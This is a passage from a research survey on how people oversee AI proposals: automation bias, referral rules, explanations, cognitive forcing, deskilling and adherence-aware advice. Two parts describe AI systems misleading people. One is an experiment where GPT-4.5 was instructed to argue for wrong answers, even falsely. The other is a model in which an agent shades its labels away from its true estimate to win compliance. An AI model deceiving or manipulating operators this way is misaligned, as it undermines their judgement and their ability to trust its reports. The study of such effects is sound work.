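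In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the clocks on in every other block. The clocks did not clearly increase over-reliance on help shown first. But people who had worked with the clocks kept up the pace after they disappeared, so the blocks without clocks were not a reliable comparison.

The second experiment fixed this by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with or without clocks. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is without clocks and the second is with them. The last column shows how often people gave the same answer as the agent when its proposal was wrong or second-best. Swaroop and colleagues use this to measure over-reliance, although it includes people who would have made the same mistake alone.

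| Help | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Poor proposals matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Shown first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after own answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mixture | 76 → 54 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 50% → 44% |

The three kinds of help gave similar results without clocks. With clocks, people who saw the help first became much faster than the other two assisted groups and matched more of the agent's poor proposals. Their scores did not drop noticeably, because the agent was often right.

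The better design therefore depends on how serious an error is. At the speeds in the table, people under pressure would earn about 65 points an hour and drop 23 if they saw the help first, compared with about 50 earned and 16 dropped if they answered first. Showing the help first is probably better for sorting customer emails, but having people answer first is perhaps better for prescribing medicine.

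People who matched more poor proposals in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too, though personality questionnaires barely predicted who they would be. Swaroop and colleagues used this consistency to explore how a system might adapt to each person, looking at participants under time pressure who got the random mixture. On hard puzzles, the half who over-relied more scored 55% when the help came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. On easy puzzles, they did about as well either way and were faster with help first. The other half generally gained little accuracy from answering first and lost time.

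This suggests making over-reliant people answer hard cases before they see the help, and showing everyone else the help at once. But the researchers noticed the pattern by dividing up existing data, and did not build a system that switches between the two approaches. Also, all the information needed to solve the puzzles was on the screen, whereas a doctor has to draw on prior knowledge and may find an agent's reasons harder to check.

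### Choosing how many cases to refer

Pressure also depends on how many cases arrive at once, which an agent that routes cases can control. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025), an agent examines a batch of radar objects, labels some as hostile or harmless, and refers the rest to an operator, who judges them without seeing the agent's assessment. The operator becomes less accurate as the number of referred objects increases.

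The system gives each object a referral index, which is the expected saving from passing it on:

referral index = expected cost if the agent decides − expected cost if the operator decides at that workload

In the researchers' experiment, the penalty is 12 for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm. The probabilities and error rates in this example are invented. Suppose the agent assigns an object a 50% chance of being hostile. Its better option is to call the object hostile, with an expected penalty of 0.5 × 8 = 4. An operator who has six objects to judge and gets 10% of each kind wrong has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.1 × 12 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 8 = 1. The index is 4 − 1 = 3, so the agent should consider referring the object. If the chance of its being hostile is only 5%, the expected penalty is 0.6 for the agent and 0.82 for the operator, so the agent should keep it.

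Suppose there are 12 objects at 50%, and an operator who is given all 12 misclassifies 30% of them. Each object's index then falls to 1. Referring all 12 would save 12 in total, while referring only six would save 18.

The full rule repeats this calculation for every permitted workload. Each time, the system ranks the objects by index, takes as many from the top as the workload allows, and adds up their indices. It then picks the workload with the highest total. Ranking is enough because the model assumes that the operator's error rates depend only on how many objects arrive, not on which ones. It also assumes that the operator and the agent make independent errors, so the index will overstate the benefit of referring objects that confuse both.

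To measure how accuracy falls with load, the researchers gave people two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to classify using a decision tree. Following the tree correctly would catch 87% of hostile objects and raise false alarms on 4.6% of harmless ones. The system labelled unfinished objects more or less at random. The results roughly matched a simple model in which people follow the tree correctly for ten objects and leave the rest to chance, so accuracy may fall largely because people run out of time, not because they judge each object less well. The researchers excluded 10 of the 28 participants for completing less than 55% of the objects, so the measurements leave out the people who struggled most with the load.

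In a second experiment, 14 other participants with valid results worked on objects from 12 batches of 30, once under the ranking rule and once under a blind rule that referred seven objects per batch at random. Each person received 84 objects under the blind rule and between 70 and 100 under the ranking rule. The agent, which used a simpler tree, labelled the rest. The total penalty for errors was lower under the ranking rule, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²).

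Random referral is easy to beat, however, because it ignores what the agent has learned about the objects. In simulations, Kaza and colleagues also tried a rule that always referred the same number of objects but chose them by index. It did almost as well as the full rule, which suggests that most of the gain came from choosing the right objects to refer, and little from varying the number between batches.

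## Why operators accept wrong proposals, and what reduces it

Referring a case to an operator only helps if the operator can correct the agent's mistakes. Operators often accept wrong proposals on cases they would have got right alone. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of this bias. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

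Operators make an error of commission when they follow a wrong proposal, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the agent did not flag it, for example by skimming a scan tagged "normal" and overlooking a tumour. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) traced errors of omission to lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission to neglecting other information and believing that the machine had better judgement. A remedy for one kind may therefore do little for the other.

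### Counting changed minds

A good agent makes few mistakes, so an experiment on ordinary cases would contain too few wrong proposals to study. Researchers therefore plant errors, or pick cases they know the agent gets wrong. They then compare operators' accuracy on those cases with and without the agent's proposal. They can measure unassisted accuracy by asking operators for a first answer before showing them the proposal.

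*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses these pairs of answers to calculate two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that operators correct after seeing a right proposal. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that operators keep after seeing a wrong proposal. Ideally, both would be 100%.

The counts below come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw CORA's answer and could change their own. CORA is a language model that searches medical texts and cites what it finds.

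| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Ended right | Ended wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 | AI reliance: 64.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 | Self-reliance: 64.6% |

In the other 517 decisions, the physician and CORA were both right or both wrong at first. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the first answer and the proposal agree, because an operator who keeps that answer could be relying on the agent or on their own judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes them for the same reason.

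Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 mistakes after seeing a right answer from CORA, and gave up 17 right answers after seeing a wrong one. (They also abandoned six right answers that CORA agreed with.)

An agreement rate would count both kinds of change alike, along with cases where the operator would have given the agent's label anyway.

The ratios also show how a remedy can lower accuracy. Suppose a warning makes these physicians more suspicious of everything CORA proposes, so that they keep 39 of the 48 right answers instead of 31 but make only 94 of the 171 possible corrections instead of 110 (39 and 94 are invented figures). They keep eight more right answers but make 16 fewer corrections, which leaves them with eight fewer right answers overall. There were 3.6 times as many chances to correct a mistake as to be misled, so the warning would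 improve accuracy only if self-reliance rose by more than 3.6 percentage points for every point that AI reliance fell. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes the loss caused by relying on the agent too much or too little overall from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart.

However, asking for a first answer may change the second. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that people may anchor on their first answer and that many real decisions do not include one. These ratios may therefore understate over-reliance where operators see the proposal from the start.

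### Wrong proposals in medicine

To avoid this problem, researchers can have the same people read the same cases on separate occasions, with and without help. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. The radiologists read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from AI software and once without. The software had raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

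In the table, the first figure in each pair is without the software and the second is with it.

| Readers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (3) | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.66 |
| Moderately experienced (3) | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Very experienced (3) | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
| All nine | 0.88 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.79 |

Sensitivity rose significantly for the inexperienced readers and for the group as a whole. The fall in the inexperienced readers' specificity could be due to chance (p = 0.20), but their ratings of the falsely marked spots are stronger evidence of automation bias. They were certain that the spot was not an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only seven with them. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the marks, up from nine without. The very experienced readers were certain 19 times with or without the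 marks.

The researchers probably made over-reliance more likely by first showing the radiologists five examples in which the software was right and telling them to look at its marks before the original images. False alarms were also far more common than they would be in ordinary practice. But the study may have missed errors of omission, because the researchers chose scans for the software's true and false alarms rather than for aneurysms it had missed. Many of the radiologists trusted that the company had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss.

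That attitude can be dangerous when an alarm fails. In a simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used an automated aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the aid failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they had worked manually.

Experience reduces over-reliance but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These gaps overstate how much wrong suggestions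 reduce accuracy, because they compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with correct ones rather than to unaided readings.

Training in the use of AI does not fully prevent operators from accepting wrong proposals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their top-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%.

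According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so making the advice optional did not prevent the harm. But the comparison group received error-free advice, so the trial does not show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI advice. They were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

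### An adviser that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that whether people stop listening to an agent that keeps giving them wrong answers depends on whether they learn the right ones.

Their participants, mostly psychology students, first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, the language model GPT-4.5, and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the third experiment, with 420 people, it argued for the right answer on either all of the first four questions or none of them. On the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that the participant had given with high confidence, 95% on average. The table shows how often participants gave up that answer after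 a conversation.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Participants told the right answers | Participants not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Participants who never learned the right answers gave up their own answer at least as often when the adviser had always been wrong as when it had not (48% versus 38%, a difference that could be due to chance). In the earlier experiments, participants relied heavily on the adviser at first, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of its mistakes.

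Feedback taught people whether to trust the adviser in general, but not how to recognise a false argument. After four right answers, each confirmed, two-thirds of participants let the adviser talk them out of a fifth right answer. A more accurate agent's rare errors can therefore be harder to catch, because operators have good reason to trust the agent.

The figures are high partly because GPT-4.5 was told to persuade as effectively as it could, even by making false statements. In the same experiment, participants who saw only a one-line message giving the adviser's answer gave up their own answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation. Most classification software is closer to the one-line message, but agents that discuss their proposals with operators may be more persuasive.

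A conversation that makes an agent more useful can also make people check its proposals less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Each person received three recommendations from an AI assistant, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. The assistant first asked half the participants two questions about their preferences. Those participants spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were also more likely to accept an error in something a question had covered, perhaps because they felt they had already dealt with it together with the assistant.

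### The dispute over explanations

An agent's reason for its proposal can help an operator reject a wrong label if the reason is clearly bad, but a fluent reason can make a wrong label seem more credible. Schemmer and colleagues tabulated earlier experiments, some of which found that explanations helped, some that they made no difference and some that they did harm. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in performance between people who saw an AI's explanations and people who saw only its predictions.

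Schemmer and colleagues' own result was fairly favourable. They asked 199 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After giving a first answer, half saw only the agent's label, and half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent was right on only half of the reviews in the experiment, though it was 86% accurate on such reviews in general. A rise in AI reliance would matter more at 86% accuracy.

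Other explanations have made people worse at resisting wrong proposals. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown explanations with examples had higher AI reliance than those shown only the features behind the prediction, but their self-reliance was an estimated 1.0 to 24.6% lower than that of people shown no explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

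More persuasive explanations do not seem to help. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations clearly changed people's accuracy. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the extra reliance across the explanation groups was on wrong predictions.

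Participants in that experiment relied more on the proposals even though they learned the right answer after every decision. The most extreme style increased reliance less than the neutral one did and slowed people down, perhaps because they found it unconvincing.

In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, written reasons raised the share of right decisions by 2.1 percentage points when people saw one combined verdict and by 3.8 points when they also saw the separate verdicts. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without reasons and 37.7% with them, so the reasons did not appear to help them catch errors.

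These results may differ because some explanations save the operator more work in checking the proposal than others. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea with 731 people who used a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. On hard mazes, where tracing a route already drawn is much easier than finding one, explanations that were easy to check reduced over-reliance. This fits the effort rule described earlier, that operators are more likely to check a case themselves when checking takes less effort.

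Many explanations do not make checking easier. Highlighted words in a hotel review may show what influenced the agent, but the reader still has to work out whether the review is fake. In Zheng and colleagues' pilot study, 21 people each saw one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and another that misreported a fact from its sources. Six noticed the broken requirement, which they could check against their instructions, but only one noticed the factual error, which they had to check against a source.

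Evidence can be easier to use than reasons. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, for example, quotations without a verdict helped people and caused no clear harm. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to look at the evidence.

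Citations gave the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study something to check, and were often useful. Where a majority of raters judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% where none did. But in 23 cases, a physician who started with the right answer judged that a citation supported CORA's wrong one, and kept the right answer in only eight. When physicians who started with the right answer saw no support for CORA's wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases.

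The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because a physician already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have judged its citations more generously. A citation can also support a statement in general without showing that it applies to the patient. Checking citations is only useful if the operator knows enough to tell whether the statement applies to the patient.

### Making operators think first

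A designer can make it harder to accept a proposal without thinking, instead of changing the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called such designs cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce carbohydrates while preserving flavour. Some got a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others had to give their own answer first, press a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI.

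The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it the most, so an employer who chooses software by user satisfaction may reject the safest version. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking.

In a later test under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues' participants matched fewer of the agent's poor proposals when they answered first, but they took longer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared several remedies for over-reliance on language models. According to a summary by Marusich and colleagues, persistent disclaimers tended to improve reliance, while other remedies could reduce over-reliance but slow decisions.

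*AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI either as a first opinion or as a second opinion after their own. In either order, physicians with AI did better than those with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The benefit of AI advice therefore does not depend on the operator answering first, though answering first may still reduce harm when the advice is wrong.

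How much time a delay adds depends on which scans it applies to. Radiologists in the German programme spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal", so a 30-second wait would nearly triple that time. Adding 30 seconds to one reading of each of the 260,739 scans in the AI group would take about 2,170 hours, compared with about 19 hours if the wait applied only to the 2,233 alerts. Delaying only the alerts would target errors of commission but would not help radiologists catch cancers in scans with no alert.

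Another approach is to show the operator which proposals need the most scrutiny. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average from three other language models.

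Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so the benefit could have come from either. The traffic light may also work less well on natural errors than on planted ones. If ChatGPT makes a mistake that the other models would make too, they may rate its answer highly, and a green light would then increase over-reliance.

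### Practice and accountability

Practice on wrong proposals can teach operators to check. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated plant using an automated aid. Those who had experienced the aid failing during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Results from aviation are mixed. In one study, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, while other training reduced student pilots' errors of omission.

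Practice has to resemble the job. If an agent is right on 95 of every 100 cases but a trainer plants errors in half of the practice cases, operators may learn to reject proposals far too often. Planting errors during real work would keep the practice realistic, but it would take time away from real cases, and the system would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it. Feedback also requires someone to establish the correct classification, which in screening can mean extra tests or years of waiting.

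Holding operators accountable for their decisions can also help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found lower rates of automation bias among people they held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But operators will protect themselves against whichever mistakes they expect to answer for, so it matters what they are held accountable for.

Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled by possible legal consequences to follow up a finding by the software, even if they doubted it. Another said that such findings unsettle referring doctors, and that radiologists then have to justify disagreeing. A hospital that questions radiologists only when they overrule the software gives them a reason to accept the software's proposals. If the hospital also reviewed a sample of accepted proposals, radiologists would risk being questioned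 for accepting a wrong one too.

### Losing the skill

An operator may also accept a wrong proposal because they can no longer recognise that it is wrong, as Bainbridge's argument about fading skills implies. Over-reliance would then grow even if their trust in the agent stayed the same, because they would have less knowledge of their own to check its proposals against.

The most direct clinical evidence comes from Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall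 of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Other things may also have changed between the two periods. After AI was introduced, the centres decided by date which colonoscopies would use it, so doctors did not simply save the easier patients for unaided work. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment did not capture. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, also rose from 795 before the introduction to 1,382 after, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

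The results with AI make an explanation other than lost skill more plausible. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the unaided rate before AI was introduced. That difference could be chance. But if AI normally helps doctors find more adenomas, the rate should have been higher, unless the patients or working conditions had changed or doctors had lost enough skill to cancel the benefit.

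Even if the fall was real, three months is too short to show whether it would continue, stop or reverse with regular unaided practice. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI and others without it for several months, then have both groups work unaided on comparable patients.

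## Advising an operator who may not follow

The simplest design is an agent that works out the best decision and proposes it. This assumes the operator will follow the proposal, but operators often do not. At an American auto parts retailer, software flagged underperforming products for removal from the shelves, and merchants overrode 71% of its recommendations.

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested whether the merchants were right in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, some stores honoured the merchants' overrides while a random selection of other stores ignored them. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.8%.

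George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the merchants' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% on products that were new to the market. The software had no sales history for these products, but merchants could ask their contacts at the parts manufacturers, who hear about early demand from car dealerships. The overrides still lowered profitability overall because most of the products were older.

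An operator who rejects the agent's advice can be making a mistake, or can be acting on something the agent has no data on. Either way, a designer who expects rejections may need the agent to give different advice than it would give an operator who always follows.

### When following half the advice is worse than following none

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe what happens when an operator follows only some of the agent's advice:

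policy carried out = θ × advised policy + (1 − θ) × operator's habit

Here θ is adherence, the probability that the operator follows a piece of advice, and the habit is what the operator would do without advice. The agent in effect decides alone when θ is 1, and its advice changes nothing when θ is 0. The model does not include operators' reasons for refusing advice.

A mixture of the agent's policy and the operator's habit can do worse than either one alone. Suppose a customs officer can clear a parcel now, for a reward of 0.6, or hold it (the numbers here are invented). Holding it earns a reward of 1 if the officer then follows the agent's advice about which test to run, and 0 otherwise. The officer's habit is to clear parcels at once and, after a hold, to run the wrong test.

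The best decision is always to hold the parcel and run the right test, so an agent trained as if it decided alone will always advise "hold". But this officer runs the right test only with probability θ, so a held parcel is worth θ on average, not 1. Holding beats clearing only if θ is above 0.6. Allowing for the chance that the officer ignores the advice to hold in the first place,

value of advising "hold" = θ × θ + (1 − θ) × 0.6

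| Adherence | Advise "hold" | Advise "clear now" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

An officer who follows 30% of the advice does worse than one who ignores it all, because the advice leads to a situation that the officer handles badly alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the example of a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing.

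They prove that for any adherence strictly between 0 and 1, and any size of loss, there is a problem in which advice designed for a perfectly obedient operator leaves the real one that much worse off than habit. An agent that takes adherence into account never does worse than habit, since it can always recommend the habit itself, and its results never get worse as adherence rises. The best advice changes in jumps as adherence changes, with a single jump at 0.6 in the customs example. In every problem, the ordinary best policy is also the best advice once adherence is close enough to 1.

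Finding the adjusted advice is no harder than solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The designer assumes that each piece of advice leads to the consequences of the advised action with probability θ, and otherwise to those of the operator's habitual action.

Problems constructed for a proof don't show how much adherence matters in practice. In a standard machine-maintenance problem, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found that ignoring adherence lost up to 13.3% of the achievable value when the operator's habit was never to repair the machine. The loss disappeared once adherence reached 0.88. When the habit was to repair the machine only after a breakdown, the loss was at most 4.0%. In a simplified drug-dosing problem, it ranged from 6.5% to almost nothing, depending on the doctor's usual dose. These are all simulations, but they suggest that a designer should find out what operators do without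 advice, as well as how often they follow it.

### Separate cases

Most of the classification jobs described so far involve separate cases, and for these the problem largely goes away. Let q(a) be the expected payoff from label a, and h the payoff from the operator's habit. Then

value of advising label a = θ × q(a) + (1 − θ) × h

The second term is the same whatever the agent advises, and θ scales every label's payoff equally, so the agent should propose the label with the highest payoff. A radiologist who follows 30% of proposals should get the same proposals as one who follows 90%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet make the same exception for patients who arrive independently.

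Adherence changes the best advice if one decision affects the next, as holding a parcel does, or if operators follow some labels more readily than others. Suppose a nurse sorts patients into "urgent", "soon" and "routine", and that for one patient these labels are worth 1, 0.8 and 0.5 (again, invented numbers). The nurse would choose "routine" without advice, but would accept a proposal of "urgent" 30% of the time and "soon" 90% of the time. Proposing "urgent" is then worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average, and proposing "soon" is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. "Soon" is therefore the better advice, even though "urgent" is the better label. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to let adherence vary with the advice, because people may well be more willing to follow advice close to what they would have done anyway.

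The nurse will probably take "soon" to be the agent's best estimate, and may go on to treat similar patients as less urgent than they are. A nurse who discovers what the agent is doing may stop trusting it. The model includes neither risk, so a designer should be wary of using it to shade labels in this way.

An agent can give the operator some choice without misstating its estimate. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) proposes recommending several actions that are nearly as good as the best and letting the person choose. Small losses add up over a long series of decisions, so the method also checks that the total stays within a set limit.

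### Saying nothing

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent withhold advice at any step, in which case the operator acts from habit. When the agent does advise, the operator follows the advice with a probability that can depend on both the situation and the advice.

Constant advice is annoying, so Chen and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty, β, from the agent's reward each time it advises. They prove that an agent following the best policy under this penalty advises only when advising now, and as well as possible afterwards, is worth at least β more than giving no further advice.

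That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the agent incurs a charge for later advice too. With adherence at 0.8, advising the customs officer to hold a parcel is worth 0.76, which is 0.16 more than silence. But the agent also has to advise on the test whenever the officer holds the parcel, so it gives 1.8 pieces of advice per parcel on average. Advising a hold is therefore worthwhile only if the charge is below 0.16 / 1.8, or about 0.09. At a charge of 0.1, the agent should say nothing, even though the gain of 0.16 is larger than the charge for one piece of advice.

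If nobody can quantify how disruptive an interruption is, the designer can instead limit the average number of pieces of advice per task. Chen and colleagues show that the two approaches are closely related.

One experiment tested the penalty for giving advice in a game where a bird has to collect stars and avoid walls. One simulated player went for the stars and the other played safe. With a penalty of 0.3, the agent rarely advised the star-chaser in the opening stretch, which was full of stars, but gave advice once walls appeared. It rarely advised the cautious player in the stretch full of walls. No people took part, so the experiment shows that the method can find a player's weak spots, but not that people would welcome the advice.

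### Learning how often people follow

A new agent has no record of how often its operator follows advice. Chen and colleagues' algorithm starts by assuming that the operator always will. It works out the best advice, gives it for one run of the task, and counts how often the operator complied. It then sets its estimate of the compliance rate to the observed rate plus a safety margin, capped at 1, and plans again. The margin shrinks as observations accumulate.

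For example, suppose the customs officer follows advice about the test half the time, and the margin is 1/√n after n pieces of advice (the real formula is more elaborate). After 25 held parcels, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the agent still advises "hold". After 400, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, which is below the threshold, so the agent switches to "clear now".

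The optimism is useful because it leads the agent to test its estimate. An agent that starts with too high an estimate advises the officer to hold parcels and sees the officer refuse. An agent that started with an estimate of 0.3 would always advise "clear now", so this officer would never hold a parcel and the agent would never find out whether its estimate was too low. The drawback of the optimism is that each parcel earns 0.55 on average instead of 0.60 until the agent changes its advice.

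Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of runs in which the agent's advice is noticeably worse than the best. This limit grows with the square of the number of steps in the task, while the limit for the comparable general-purpose method grows with the cube. The result assumes that the agent already has an accurate model of the task and of the operator's habit.

Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, drop the need for a model of the task. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate, called Q, of the total future reward from each action in each state. After an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state, ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate part of the way toward r plus the value of the best action in the new state. The adherence-aware version moves it toward

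r + γ × [θ × (value of the best advice in the new state) + (1 − θ) × (value of the habit there)]

where γ discounts later rewards. For a held parcel, with no discounting, this comes to θ × 1 + (1 − θ) × 0, the same value as before. The algorithm estimates θ as the share of its advice that the operator has followed so far. Faros and colleagues prove that its estimates settle on the correct values if adherence is constant and the algorithm has the operator's habit in advance.

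Adherence is hard to measure because, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out, when the advice matches what the operator would have done anyway, nobody can tell whether the operator followed it. Suppose the advice matches the operator's own choice in 60 of 100 cases, and the operator follows it in 20 of the other 40. Adherence is 50%, but an agent that counts every decision matching its advice as adherence will estimate 80%. In the customs example, that error would make the agent wrongly advise "hold".

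### What a refusal means

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume that an operator who does not follow the advice falls back on habit, which may lead to the same action. Chen and colleagues assume that the operator chooses an action other than the recommended one, in proportion to how often they would normally choose each.

The difference is large when there are only two labels. Suppose an operator is right 75% of the time alone and follows the agent's correct advice 60% of the time. If refusing means falling back on habit, the operator is right in the 60% of cases where they follow the advice and in 75% of the other 40%, or 90% in all. If refusing means picking the other label, the operator is right only 60% of the time, which is worse than with no advice. An agent using Chen and colleagues' model should withhold advice from this operator.

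The proof behind the optimistic algorithm assumes that advising an action never makes the operator less likely to take it. That seems reasonable on average, since correct proposals usually raised accuracy in the experiments described earlier. But it could fail for an operator who distrusts the agent enough to do the opposite, and the proof does not cover that case.

*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a more general model, in which any piece of advice can lead to any action with its own probability. This also covers partial compliance, such as a driver who speeds up by less than a driving assistant recommends. But the model takes more data to fit, because with ten labels it has 90 separate probabilities to estimate in each situation, while the simpler model has ten adherence rates and the operator's habit.

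### What the operator was going to do

So far the agent has had to work around the operator's habit. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) argue in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* that what the operator intends to do in a particular case is also evidence about that case.

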